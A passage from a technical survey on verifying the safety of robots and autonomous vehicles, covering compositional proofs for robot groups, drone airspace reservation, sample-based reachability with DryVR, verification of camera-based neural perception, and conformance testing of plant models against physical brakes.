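Suppose the motion of each vehicle i depends only on its own state, its own command and the elapsed time, and that an environment model Eᵢ covers this motion. Then the conjunction E₁ ∧ E₂ ∧ … ∧ E_N covers the motion of the whole group. In any step of the group, every vehicle takes a step of its own plant, and all these steps last the same length of time. Each Eᵢ allows vehicle i's step, so the conjunction allows all the steps together.

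This argument fails if one vehicle physically affects another. For example, a drone pushes air downwards, which makes a second drone flying underneath it sink. A model computed for a drone flying alone leaves out this effect. Engineers can add it as a disturbance with a known bound, but the bound usually holds only while the drones keep some distance from each other, so the invariant has to include that distance.

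The conjunction of the models still covers the group when the vehicles share a disturbance, such as a gust that hits every drone, as long as each model allows for every possible gust. It also allows runs in which opposite winds hit neighbouring drones, so it may be looser than necessary. The vehicles' software can share any data, because shared data belong to the controller and are covered in its half of the proof.

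### Robots that form a line

*Koord* (Ghosh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) is a programming language for groups of robots, designed around this division. Each robot runs the same program, reads its position from a sensor port, writes a target to an actuator port and exchanges data with the others through shared variables. Time advances in rounds. In each round, the robots act one after another, in any order, and then all move for one control period.

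One Koord program of about ten lines arranges robots in a line. Each robot publishes its position in a shared list. The two end robots stay where they are, and every other robot sets its target to the midpoint of its two neighbours' published positions. The safety requirement is that every robot stays inside a rectangular fence.

Hsieh's invariant is that every robot's position, target and published position are inside the fence. The proof also needs a port assumption, which is a guard–reachset assumption for a single robot. Under this assumption, if a robot's position and target are inside the fence, its position stays inside for the next ΔT.

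When a robot acts, it publishes its position, which is inside the fence. Its new target is also inside, because it is the midpoint of two points inside a rectangle. When the robots move, the invariant ensures that each robot meets the condition of its port assumption, so every robot stays inside. The targets and published positions don't change during the motion. The invariant therefore always holds if every robot's position, target and published position start inside the fence.

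Whether the program keeps the robots inside the fence depends on the fence's shape. In an L-shaped yard, the midpoint between two robots in different arms of the L can be outside the yard, and the program would send a third robot there.

Up-to-date positions matter less. *CyPhyHouse* (Ghosh, Jansch-Porto et al., 2019) describes the software that runs Koord programs. It implements shared variables with messages over Wi-Fi, on the assumption that few or no messages get lost. If a message is lost, a robot uses its neighbour's old position. That position was also inside the fence, so the midpoint still is, and the fence proof still holds.

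Ghosh and colleagues first ran their prover on the program without the port assumption. It returned a counterexample because nothing limited where a robot could move. With the assumption, the proof succeeded in 14 seconds for three robots and about a minute for fifteen.

### An assumption that leaves out speed

The port assumption is a claim about a particular vehicle, and the simulated quadrotor violated it until the team retuned its flight controller. The simulated flights began at sampled points and headed for sampled targets. The Koord paper, Hsieh's dissertation and Ghosh's *Separation of Distributed Coordination and Control for Programming Reliable Robotics* (2020) do not give the starting speeds.

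The omission is serious because an assumption about position and target alone has to hold at every speed the vehicle can have, as with the shuttle. Rounds in CyPhyHouse last 0.1 seconds by default, so a drone flying to a target is already moving when most rounds begin, and flights that all start from rest would test the assumption only for the first round.

A simple drone shows how the assumption can pass such a test and still be false. Let it obey

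d*vel*/dt = ω²(*tgt* − *pos*) − 2ω *vel*,

which is the damped vehicle from earlier with a damping ratio of 1. From rest, it never overshoots a fixed target. Now take ω = 2 per second and a fence at 10 metres, and suppose the drone is at 9.8 metres, moving outwards at 3 metres per second, with its target also at 9.8. Position and target are both inside the fence, but a tenth of a second later the drone is at 10.05.

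For this drone, we can repair the assumption by adding one quantity, z = *pos* + *vel*/ω. The equations of motion then become

- d*pos*/dt = ω(z − *pos*)
- dz/dt = ω(*tgt* − z)

The position always moves towards z, and z always moves towards the target. So if all three are inside the fence, the position and z stay inside however long the command lasts. The drone in the example had z = 11.3, so the new condition excludes it. A drone at rest has z equal to its position, so a group that starts at rest inside the fence meets the condition from the beginning. The midpoint argument doesn't change, and the program never has to read the speed.

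So a group of these drones stays inside the fence, even though the original assumption about them is false. A real quadrotor must tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so its port assumption would have to limit tilt as well as speed. Alternatively, each round could be long enough for the drones to come to rest, but then, as with the waiting shuttle, nobody could redirect them in the meantime.

### Checking one event at a time

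Within a round, a robot may read a value that another robot has just published, so the result can depend on who acts first. A formula for the controller's whole turn therefore has to include every order. Hsieh finds that the size of this formula is proportional to N! · N · n, where N is the number of robots and n is the number of events, the separate pieces of code a robot can run on its turn. Ten robots can act in 3,628,800 orders, and Hsieh's version of the line program has two events, so the product is about 73 million.

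If any single event, run by any robot from any state in the invariant, ends in the invariant, then the robots can run their events in any order without leaving it. This follows by induction, since the first robot's event leaves the system in the invariant, the second robot starts from there, and so on to the last. The solver therefore has to check only one case for each event of each robot, which is N · n cases in total, or 20 for ten robots with two events each.

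In some programming languages, this shortcut would reject correct programs. For example, suppose two robots must each flip their own lamp once per round, and the invariant is that the lamps match. The lamps match at the end of every round, but not between the two flips. Koord's original rules avoid this problem because they let a robot skip its turn. Any event can then be the only one in its round, so each event must preserve the invariant anyway.

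### Keeping the robots apart

The fence proof does not show that the robots avoid hitting each other. Suppose four robots are on a straight track, with the end robots at 0 and 3, robot 1 at 2 and robot 2 at 1. Robot 1 heads for 0.5 and robot 2 for 2.5, so they meet head-on. In the model they pass through each other and stay inside the fence, but real robots would crash, and after that neither would move as its own model predicts. The fence proof therefore depends on the robots not colliding.

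Ghosh and colleagues prove that robots stay safely apart in a delivery program where they divide up a list of places to visit. A robot accepts a job only if its planned path is more than a distance ρ from every path the other robots have published, and a lock lets only one robot choose at a time. The port assumption is that each robot stays within β of its path. Any two robots are then more than ρ − 2β apart, which guarantees a safety distance ε if 2β + ε ≤ ρ. If ε is one metre and β is half a metre, this condition requires ρ to be at least two metres.

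Old data are dangerous here. A robot that has missed its neighbour's latest path may choose one that crosses it.

The team checked the port assumption for two simulated vehicles. The drone's reachable set stayed within β of its path, but the car's did not, because it had to reverse to make one of the turns. The proof about the program is still correct, but it gives no guarantee for this car. The engineers could plan gentler paths for the car, or allow it a larger β and keep other vehicles further away.

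*Multiparty Motion Coordination* (Majumdar, Yoshida and Zufferey, 2020) also attaches assumptions and guarantees to each robot's movements. Its conditions ensure that movements are compatible and collision-free, and its type system describes how the whole group coordinates.

### Reserving blocks of airspace

Keeping whole paths apart wastes space, since two drones can safely pass through the same spot at different times. Hsieh, Sibai and colleagues (2020), in *SkyTrakx*, present a toolkit for drone traffic in which each aircraft reserves blocks of space and time. The idea comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which calls such a reservation an operation volume. It is a list of regions and times,

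(R₁, T₁), (R₂, T₂), …, (R_k, T_k).

The aircraft must be in R₁ from time T₁ until T₂, then in R₂ until T₃, and so on. From T_k onwards it stays in R_k.

A central airspace manager keeps a record of every aircraft's blocks, and the protocol works as follows:

1. An aircraft asks the manager for the blocks it needs.
2. The manager adds them to the aircraft's record if they overlap with no other aircraft's record. Whether or not it adds them, it replies with the current record.
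3. If the reply contains the whole plan, the aircraft copies the record and flies. Otherwise it gives back anything it doesn't need and tries again.
4. When the aircraft reaches its last region, it releases all its other blocks.

The separation proof combines two facts. First, the manager's records never overlap, because a request adds blocks only after the overlap check, a reply changes nothing, and a release only removes blocks. Second, each aircraft's copy never contains more than the manager's record for it, because the aircraft copies the record from a reply and removes a block from its copy before it notifies the manager. The copies therefore don't overlap either, so if every aircraft stays inside its own blocks, no two can be at the same point at the same time. Hsieh uses the first fact as the invariant and the second as the auxiliary predicate.

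The second fact holds even when messages are slow. The danger is that an aircraft releases a block while an older reply that still includes it is on the way, then takes the block back when that reply arrives, after the manager has given it to another aircraft. The protocol prevents this because an aircraft waits for its reply before it releases anything, and accepts another reply only after making a new request. Messages from the same aircraft arrive in order, so the manager handles the release before it answers that request.

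The software tool Dione proved the first fact automatically. The team proved the second by hand because Dione cannot represent continuous time or message delays.

The protocol treats each aircraft as a point, so two aircraft could fly on either side of the border between their blocks with their rotors touching. In practice, each block needs a margin for the aircraft's size and another for the air the aircraft disturbs.

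The argument also depends on every aircraft staying in its blocks. Hsieh and colleagues compute the blocks from DryVR's reachable sets for a quadrotor and a fixed-wing plane, which makes violations unlikely but not impossible. If one aircraft strays, the records still don't overlap, so the others remain safe from each other, but it could hit any of them. The straying aircraft reports the violation to the manager, and the protocol specifies nothing further. Hsieh and colleagues suggest adding a short-range collision-avoidance system like those on airliners, and say that handling unavoidable violations, such as those after a hardware failure, needs new ideas.

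Unlike most of the proofs so far, this one also covers whether an aircraft reaches its destination. An aircraft can postpone its plan until all the others are in their last regions, and the manager will then approve it if the route avoids those regions. In one simulated landing, the fixed-wing plane cannot hover, so it reserves space to circle in until the quadrotors have cleared the runway. However, the proof assumes that the other reservations are fixed. In a busy airspace, other aircraft could keep booking the later slots first, and the protocol has no queue to prevent this.

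### What coarse blocks cost

The same reachable set can yield large or small boxes. Hsieh and colleagues compared two strategies in simulation. The coarse strategy reserves large boxes around several waypoints for long periods, and the fine strategy reserves smaller boxes for shorter periods. In the corridor test, two groups of drones start at opposite ends of a narrow passage and must pass through it. In the loop test, all the drones follow the same closed route. The figures are averages over three simulations.

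| Test | Drones | Time, coarse (s) | Time, fine (s) | Boxes checked per second, coarse | Boxes checked per second, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 | 39.8 | 27.2 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Corridor | 10 | 95.5 | 41.9 | 13.0 | 35.1 |
| Loop | 10 | 485.6 | 169.3 | 18.3 | 90.9 |
| City block | 2 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

The same safety proof holds for both strategies. A model that was too loose made the proof impossible for the braking car, but here it slows the drones down instead, because a drone that reserves the whole corridor makes the others wait outside. With ten drones using the corridor, coarse blocks more than double the total time.

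Fine blocks give the manager more boxes to compare, 2.7 times as many per second in that test. (The published table gives 2.07 because its corridor ratios are in the wrong rows.) The total work grows by less than that because the flights also finish sooner. If the rate and time columns both use the simulated clock, multiplying them gives about 1,240 boxes for the coarse strategy and 1,470 for the fine one, an increase of 19%. The same calculation gives an increase of 74% on the loop. For groups of this size, the extra work is small compared with the benefit of finishing in less than half the time.

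Fine blocks also require vehicles to keep to their schedules. If a headwind makes a drone three seconds late, the drone may be outside its block even when it is exactly on its path. A block that covers the whole corridor for a minute would still contain it. The reachable sets have to include such delays, so uncertain timing makes even fine blocks larger.

Coarse blocks are more attractive when the drones have to check for conflicts themselves. Hsieh describes an earlier protocol without a manager, in which drones regularly send each other their reachable sets for the near future and each drone looks for overlaps. The protocol represents each set as a single box so the checks can run in real time.

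## Abstractions learned from samples

The reserved blocks of airspace came from simulated flights, and nobody had proved that they contain every flight a drone can make. Such a proof is usually missing when engineers can run the plant only as a simulator, or when the plant includes a camera and a neural network. They can still prove that the controller is safe with the environment model, but they can only estimate how well the model covers the plant, by drawing sample steps and counting how many the model allows.

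The simplest estimate uses the same arithmetic as test-driving. If a model allows all of 300 independent random steps, engineers can be 95% confident that it forbids at most 1% of steps drawn the same way. An over-approximation has to allow every step. Hsieh calls models with the weaker support approximate abstractions.

### How DryVR turns simulations into reachable sets

The tool behind those blocks is DryVR. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, designed it for vehicles whose decision logic is readable code but whose motion is available only from a simulator. A single simulation shows one path. It also says something about nearby starting states if there is a limit on how fast neighbouring paths move apart, and DryVR learns such a limit from data:

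1. Draw random starting states and simulate the plant from each of them.
2. For every pair of simulated paths and every recorded time t, divide the gap between the paths by the gap at the start.
3. Find constants K and γ such that this ratio is at most Ke^(γt) at every recorded point.
4. Cover the set of starting states with small balls and simulate a path from the centre of each. If a ball has radius r, surround its path with a tube of radius rKe^(γt).
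5. If a tube avoids the unsafe states, its ball is finished. If some part of a tube lies entirely inside the unsafe states, report the system as unsafe. Otherwise split the ball into smaller ones and return to step 4.

Taking logarithms makes step 3 easy, because the condition becomes ln(ratio) ≤ γt + ln K. The points must then lie on or below a straight line, and a linear program finds the one that is lowest at the final time.

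For the inertia-free shuttle with a gain of 1 and a fixed target, the gap between two paths shrinks as e^(−t). DryVR would learn K = 1 and γ = −1, and its tubes would be exact. A bound based only on the equation's Lipschitz constant, which is 1, would let the gap grow as e^t. After five seconds, the tube from that bound would be 148 times its starting width, while the true tube would have shrunk to 1/148 of its starting width.

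*Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) applies DryVR to emergency braking. Two cars travel at 30 metres per second, 40 to 50 metres apart, and the second brakes 0.7 to 2.4 seconds after the first. The paper divides these ranges into 170 combinations and computes a bound on the collision speed for each. The bound is 17.5 metres per second for a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds. Weighting the bounds by assumed distributions of gaps and reaction times gives an average of 2.86 metres per second.

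### What the sampling theorem covers

DryVR's guarantee concerns random draws of two starting states and a time. If the constants come from k independent draws, and

k ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned bound fails for less than a share ε of all such draws. For an error of 1% and a confidence of 99%, k is 461.

The printed proof has a gap. It shows that if a line has an error above ε, k samples all miss the error with probability at most (1 − ε)^k. This bound holds for a line chosen in advance, but DryVR chooses its line after seeing the samples. For a linear program with two fitted constants, a standard result gives the bound (1 − ε)^k + kε(1 − ε)^(k−1) instead, which raises the number of draws needed from 461 to about 660.

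Lack of independence is a bigger problem in practice. Fan and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 simulations, which yield many thousands of points, but points on the same path are not independent. Twenty simulations give only ten pairs that share no path. With ten independent draws, the upper bound on the error at 95% confidence is about 30% by the original formula and 39% by the corrected one. A separate test with 1,000 new simulations per mode of the vehicle provides better evidence. Constants learned from more than 10 simulations held at 96% of the test points, and those learned from more than 20 held at over 99.9%.

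Neither the theorem nor the test covers the worst case. Suppose a car starts braking somewhere on a 100-metre stretch of road, and 10 centimetres of it are icy. About one in 500 random pairs of starting points includes a point on the ice, so 461 pairs all miss it with a probability of about 40%. The learned bound is then wrong for 0.2% of pairs, well within the permitted 1%, but a car that starts on the ice may leave its tube.

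The error rate also doesn't apply directly to the tubes. A tube uses only pairs that include the start of its own path, and usually only close pairs, while the samples come from the whole starting set. A bound that holds for 99% of all pairs could therefore fail for most of the pairs that one tube uses. For this reason, Fan and colleagues state in their safety theorem that DryVR's verdict is correct provided that the learned bound holds for every pair.

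A guard–reachset rule built from a DryVR tube is subject to the same condition, and a complete model needs many rules. With a thousand guards, each learned with 99% confidence, up to ten rules on average would miss their error target. Setting δ to 0.00001 for each guard gives 99% confidence in all of them together. By the original formula, this requires only two and a half times as many samples per guard, because the number of samples, k, grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

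### A model of what the camera reports

For a car that steers by camera, perception is harder to model than motion. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) treats the camera and its neural network as one component. It is hard to specify which images show a lane, but easier to specify the component's correct output, which is the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The paper's model replaces the component with a rule that gives a set of possible readings for each true position and heading.

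Each cell of a grid over the car's states gets its own rule. First, linear regression on labelled images predicts the typical reading from the true value, which captures any systematic bias in the camera. Then an optimisation program searches for the reading nearest this prediction that would make the controller steer the car out of the invariant from at least one state in the cell. The model allows every reading up to just short of that distance from the prediction.

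The centre of each set comes from data and its size from the safety requirement. The model is safe by construction, however poor the camera is, because it excludes every reading that would take the system out of the invariant. The team also confirmed this for the controller's C code using CBMC, a software verification tool. The camera's real readings may still fall outside the sets, so the team measured agreement, the share of test images whose readings fall inside them.

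The main test used a simulated electric car with LaneNet, an open-source lane-detection network, on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. The grid covered positions within 1.2 metres of the lane centre and headings within 15 degrees, and was divided into 40, 80 or 160 cells. In the finest grid, several cells reached more than 90% agreement. Smaller cells raised agreement because the regression fits better and a single bad state restricts fewer others. Testing only on two-lane roads also raised agreement, since the readings varied less.

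The dissertation adds an error margin. With at least 300 images per cell, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 90% confidence, that a cell's true agreement is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured figure. A cell that scores 90% therefore has a true agreement of at least about 84%, at the same confidence. For 90% confidence in all 160 cells at once, the margin would have to be about 11 points.

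The second test was of CropFollow, a camera system that steers a farm robot between rows of plants. In the dissertation's version, the robot must stay within 38 centimetres of the middle of the row and within 30 degrees of the row's direction. Beyond these limits, the network becomes unreliable. The images showed corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Agreement again rose with finer grids and was poor in states with almost no error.

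### Low agreement in the safest states

In the lane test, agreement was close to zero for a car in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead. This was because the team's safety requirement was that the car stay on the road and that its tracking error, a combined measure of distance and angle, never increase from one step to the next.

To illustrate the effect with a simplified car, suppose that in each step the controller subtracts half of the camera's reading from the car's offset, so a car at offset y with reading r moves to y − r/2. For a positive y, the offset does not grow as long as r is between 0 and 4y. The nearest bad reading is just below 0, at a distance y from the true offset, so the safe radius equals the offset. Suppose also that the camera's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres.

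| True offset (cm) | Safe radius (cm) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 95% |
| 5 | 5 | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

The camera is equally good in every row. At offset 0, a reading of 5 centimetres moves the car 2.5 centimetres off centre, which is harmless but still an increase. In a grid, the worst state in a cell sets the radius for the whole cell, so any cell that includes offset 0 gets a radius of 0. If the camera is biased, even the predicted reading may be bad there. The set of allowed readings is then empty, which is the only reason the model is "safe" in that cell.

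Hsieh and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the error measure in the requirement while keeping the camera and the network the same. When the measure counted only distance, agreement was low in a band along the lane centre, at any heading. When it combined distance and angle as the length of a vector, agreement was low only in a spot around zero error.

A looser requirement removes the problem. If the simplified car only has to stay within 120 centimetres of the centre, its safe radius at offset 0 is 240 centimetres. Hsieh's dissertation applies such a requirement to the real network, with a fixed limit on the tracking error. Agreement recovered around the centre, and low scores remained only in two corners of the grid, near the edge of the permitted set. This approach needs a separate proof that the limit defines an invariant when perception is perfect.

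### From one step to a thousand

Suppose the camera agrees with the model on 99% of steps, and the steps are independent. At ten steps a second, a 100-second drive has 1,000 steps, so the probability that all of them agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, which is one drive in 23,000. At 84% agreement, the probability of no disagreement in a single second is only 17%.

A disagreement means only that the proof doesn't cover that step. The car may well remain safe, so these figures are not accident rates. For example, the simplified car at offset 50 is safe with any reading up to 200 centimetres, but its model includes no readings above 100, because the set of allowed readings is symmetrical and the nearest bad reading is on the other side. The 0.004% is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a safe drive, but it is too low to be useful.

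The steps are also not independent, because consecutive images are nearly identical and, in Hsieh's model, the road type and the lighting stay fixed for the whole run. At the other extreme, the camera might agree on every step of 99 drives out of 100 and on no step of the last, perhaps because of low sun. The average per step is still 99%, and now 99% of drives are fully covered. But the remaining drive is more dangerous than one with scattered errors, because an error that lasts 100 seconds can take the car off the road, while a single bad reading barely moves it in a tenth of a second.

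However disagreements at different steps depend on each other, the chance of at least one in a run is at most the sum of the chances at each step. To use this bound to show that at least 99% of thousand-step runs have no disagreement, engineers need a disagreement rate of at most one in 100,000 per step. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent images with no disagreements.

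The images would also have to come from the states the car meets while driving. Hsieh sampled uniformly within each cell, but a working controller keeps the car near the lane centre, where agreement under the stricter requirement is lowest. Average agreement along a real drive can therefore be much worse than the average over the grid. Both the 2021 paper and the dissertation warn against treating agreement as the probability that the system is safe, because the sampling distribution may not match the one the car meets. The dissertation also compared 50 three-second drives under the coarsest model with drives under LaneNet, and found similar tracking errors on average. This makes the model a plausible imitation of the camera, but individual readings can still fall outside the sets when the average errors are similar.

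### Sampling whole runs

Per-step errors do not accumulate if each sample is a complete run. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) samples starting states at random and tries to prove, for each one, that the vehicle stays in its lane for K steps whatever the camera shows. A neural network trained on real or simulated images stands in for the camera. It generates an image from the vehicle's state and ten other numbers, which represent variation in conditions such as lighting and road texture. The proof covers all values of those numbers, so only the starting state is sampled.

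If the proof succeeds for a certain share of n sampled starting states, the probability that a new run is safe for K steps is at least that share minus

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

with confidence 1 − δ. The team used 2,000 starting states, so at 95% confidence the margin is 3 percentage points. Even if every proof succeeded, this formula would guarantee safety for only 97% of runs, and only up to step K.

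The result also depends on Ma and colleagues' assumption that, for every state and every condition, the image generator can produce some image within a fixed distance ε of the real one. They say this requires enough training data and a flexible enough network, but a finite set of photographs cannot establish that the assumption holds for every condition. For a small physical racing car, they used 400 hand-labelled photographs to adapt the generator, which produced greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels.

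### Confidence in the model and probability of safety

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) model the camera's errors as probabilities. They divide the states into tiles and record how often each reading occurs in each tile. Because frequencies from a finite sample are uncertain, the model stores each probability as an interval, such as 10% to 25%. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with these intervals.

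With confidence 1 − α, the model learned from the training data includes the true system, making it what the paper calls a statistically sound abstraction. If it does, each run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. In one test, an agent had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. From the far corner, the method guaranteed a success rate of at least 69% with 95% confidence (α = 5%).

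The chance that either the data are misleading or the run fails is at most α + β, but combining the two into a single figure obscures their different consequences. A failed run, which β covers, affects only that run, and over many runs such failures average out. If the data are misleading, which α covers, the model is wrong, so the promised success rate may be wrong for every run of every vehicle that relies on it. More driving under the same model does not reduce α.

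In these terms, Hsieh's camera model has no β, because every run of the model is safe, and no α, because Hsieh does not claim that the model contains all the camera's readings. The measured agreement is the share of individual readings that the model covers, which is a different quantity from α and β.

The stated 95% confidence in the waypoint test is probably too high. The published algorithm divides α among the possible readings within a tile but not among the 576 tiles. If each tile had a 5% chance of having an interval that excludes the true value, about 29 tiles would have one. Dividing α by the number of tiles as well would fix this, but it would widen the intervals and lower the guaranteed success rate.

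The guarantee is already cautious. In a related test, the model's guaranteed success rate was only 58%, while every simulated run in four separate batches succeeded. For a simulated car that uses a camera to climb a hill, both reported guarantees were 99.9%, but they apply to starting states where the car is close to the top and near full speed.

### When conditions change

All of these guarantees apply only to the conditions under which the samples were drawn. A camera network given only daytime and dawn images may behave differently at night, and adding more daytime images does not reduce that risk.

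Peper and colleagues test for such changes before deployment. They collect data in the new environment and compute which reading probabilities are plausible given those data. For each tile, they then estimate the probability that the true values lie inside the old intervals. If the true values lie inside the old intervals in every tile, the old safety guarantee still applies.

For the system as a whole, they report the median over the tiles, because tiles with little data would lower the minimum. In the waypoint test, the median was between 65% and 78% when nothing had changed. It fell to 0 in ten environments where the sensor had a constant bias of 2.45 units or more, in a space 12 units wide. These drastic changes reduced the success rate to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The team left out smaller biases because they could not clearly label those environments as inside or outside the model.

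A median also does not show how bad the worse half of the tiles are. If new lighting causes sensor errors only beside the barriers, most tiles are unaffected and the median stays high, even though the few affected tiles may determine whether the agent crashes. The theorem requires every tile to conform, so the median is useful as a warning, but a high median does not satisfy that condition.

### Bounding every image

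For some scenes, engineers don't need to sample camera images. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) compute bounds on every image that a range of states can produce. They treat each image as a set of layers, such as a cart and the pole balanced on it, that shift or rotate in known ways as the state changes.

For a given range of states, the method bounds the colour of each pixel in each layer by linear functions of the shift or rotation, and then combines the layers. A neural-network verifier turns the pixel bounds into bounds on the command, and the equations of motion turn those into a set that contains every possible next state. This over-approximation is guaranteed, so it has no error rate or confidence level. Bounding pixels without using the geometry would not work, because a slight change of camera angle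 can alter every pixel in the image.

Tests of the method covered three standard simulated tasks, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding images of the largest size took 26 seconds per time step for a two-link swinging arm. Probabilities do not accumulate over a run, but the sets grow looser with each step, especially for the arm's second link. An inductive invariant would avoid this loosening, as it would for other reachability tools.

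The proof applies to images drawn from the layered scene. Estornell and colleagues note that real-world use would need further guarantees linking the simulation to reality. A real road scene has no such layers, and a bound computed without windscreen dirt or sunset glare does not cover a camera image that contains them.

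## From the plant model to the physical vehicle

The proofs so far end at the plant, and the plant is itself a model. To conclude that a real vehicle on a real road is safe, engineers need four premises:

1. The controller preserves the invariant and guarantees the auxiliary predicate whenever it moves.
2. The environment model preserves the invariant whenever the auxiliary predicate holds.
3. The environment model covers the plant.
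4. The plant covers the physical vehicle and its surroundings, so it allows everything they can do in one control period.

If the start and safety obligations also hold, the vehicle stays safe, because the last two premises together imply that the environment model also covers the vehicle.

The first three premises can be theorems because programs, formulas and differential equations have exact definitions. A car has no such definition, so engineers can only measure it, and their measurements describe only steps it has already taken. The claim that the plant covers the vehicle, which we can call the physical premise, is therefore empirical. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof about a model applies to the real system only as far as the model is adequate.

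A plant model can be adequate without being accurate. Like the loose environment models described earlier, it can be wrong about the vehicle's most likely motion and still cover the vehicle's behavior.

### How the physical premise fails

A small difference between the plant and the physical vehicle can cause a collision, as the example of the car approaching a barrier at up to 30 metres per second shows. Its plant brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and its controller brakes whenever the gap is 78 metres or less. In the worst case, the car starts to brake about 75 metres from the barrier, which is exactly its stopping distance. The table shows how fast it hits the barrier from there if one thing differs from the plant.

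| Difference from the plant | Speed at the barrier (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Wet road, on which the car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 17.3 |
| Worn brakes, which manage 5.5 m/s² | 8.7 |
| A delay of 0.14 seconds before the brakes respond | 7.1 |
| A sensor that reads the gap as 4 metres too long | 6.9 |

The controller's code is correct in every row, and so are the three proofs. The delay is realistic, since Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) measured it in the hydraulic unit of a car brake (*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

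Other road users are harder to describe than brakes because they make decisions. Chen and Jiang start their pedestrian example from models written by experts, including one of a pedestrian who obeys the traffic rules. A proof that uses only that model does not cover someone who steps out on red. Aircraft raise the same problem. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) model a plane that avoids an intruder by flying straight or circling. They assume the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, so the proof does not cover an intruder that turns.

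### Widening the plant until it contains the data

Conformance testing is one response to these failures. Engineers run the physical system, record its behavior and enlarge the plant model until it includes the recorded behavior. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines a test case as an initial state, a sequence of inputs and the measured output. The model is reachset-conformant if, in every test case, the measured output always lies in the model's reachable set for that initial state and those inputs.

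A stricter definition requires the model to contain everything the system could do in any possible test, recorded or not. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls this requirement necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties, but notes that engineers can check it only on a finite number of samples.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues build such a model in three steps:

1. They fit an ordinary model, which predicts a single path.
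2. They add unknown quantities of limited size wherever the model may be wrong, for instance to the friction or to a sensor reading.
3. They look for the smallest limits with which the reachable sets contain every measurement. A linear program finds them.

For the braking car, the unknown quantity could be the deceleration. Suppose tests measure values between 5.5 and 6.2 metres per second squared. The plant must allow that whole range, so its longest stopping distance grows from 75 metres to about 82. The old controller, which brakes at 78 metres, can't be proved safe with this plant. The engineers therefore find the problem at their desks and make the car brake at about 85 metres instead.

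Widening the model too far makes it overly conservative, and *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) states that such a model cannot give accurate verification results. The paper deals with robots that touch things. The equations describing these robots change abruptly on contact, so the method also has to identify when the change happens.

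### Eight tests of a brake

Lützow and colleagues tested their method on a bench with a real brake disc, pad and hydraulic unit. They recorded eight hard stops from 100 kilometres per hour, using about the first 1.5 seconds of each. Every test used the same disc and pad, but their condition varied. In some tests the brake had been very hot beforehand, in two the team sprayed it with water at some stage, and in one the disc had corroded during several days in storage.

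No ordinary model fitted all the conditions well. When the team fitted one model to six of the tests together, its mean squared error in pressure was about 8 to 17 times that of models fitted to single tests. The reachset-conformant model, calibrated on the same six tests, contained all six recordings and the two the team had held back. Those two were fairly easy cases, though, because both were dry stops, while the six calibration tests included the wet and corroded ones.

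The guarantee for new tests is much weaker than this success suggests. On average, the probability that the model contains a new test is at least

1 − (number of calibrated limits) / (number of tests + 1).

The brake model has six limits and six calibration tests, so the formula gives a guarantee of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Reaching 99% would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues say that eight tests demonstrate the workflow and that useful guarantees need considerably more.

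The formula also requires the new test to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of conditions. All eight tests used the same commanded pressure, so the formula doesn't cover gentle braking. It doesn't cover a redesigned brake either. When the team doubled a gain in the pressure controller, the brake responded faster, and its response left the old model's reachable set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the stop. The team then used one new recording to widen the model, which raised the limit on one pressure term from 1.30 to 1.71 and the limit on the torque reading from 0.27 to 0.73. The widened model contains that recording by construction, but a single test is poor evidence that the model will contain the next one.

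Engineers can test parts separately and then connect their models. The team connected a neural network model of the hydraulic unit to a physical model of the friction. For a car with N parts and k variants of each, this approach requires N·k models instead of kᴺ, but the connected model is looser than one calibrated as a whole.

### A controller needs more than reachable sets

Reachable sets describe each moment separately, so a feedback controller designed for a model can increase the error on a real vehicle with the same reachable sets. Suppose a gust pushes a drone one metre to the left or right, and the drone stays there. In the model, the drone instead swings to the opposite side by the second reading. The reachable sets are identical because, at each reading, both the real drone and the modelled one can be one metre left or one metre right. A controller designed for the model would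 push the drone one metre further in the direction of the first reading to cancel the expected swing, which would double the real drone's error.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) therefore distinguishes three relations. Reachset conformance compares outputs at each time. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce every complete output sequence, which rules out the swinging drone. Simulation conformance also requires the model to reproduce the sequence of internal states, so engineers have to measure those states.

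Trace conformance is the behaviour inclusion described earlier, and it is enough for the safety of a controller that reads only those outputs. The same kind of linear program can establish any of the three for a set of recordings. The team tested the method on two simulated systems and on recordings from an industrial robot. The resulting models covered unseen behaviour more reliably than those from two simpler methods, with sets of similar or smaller size.

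### Checking every step while the vehicle runs

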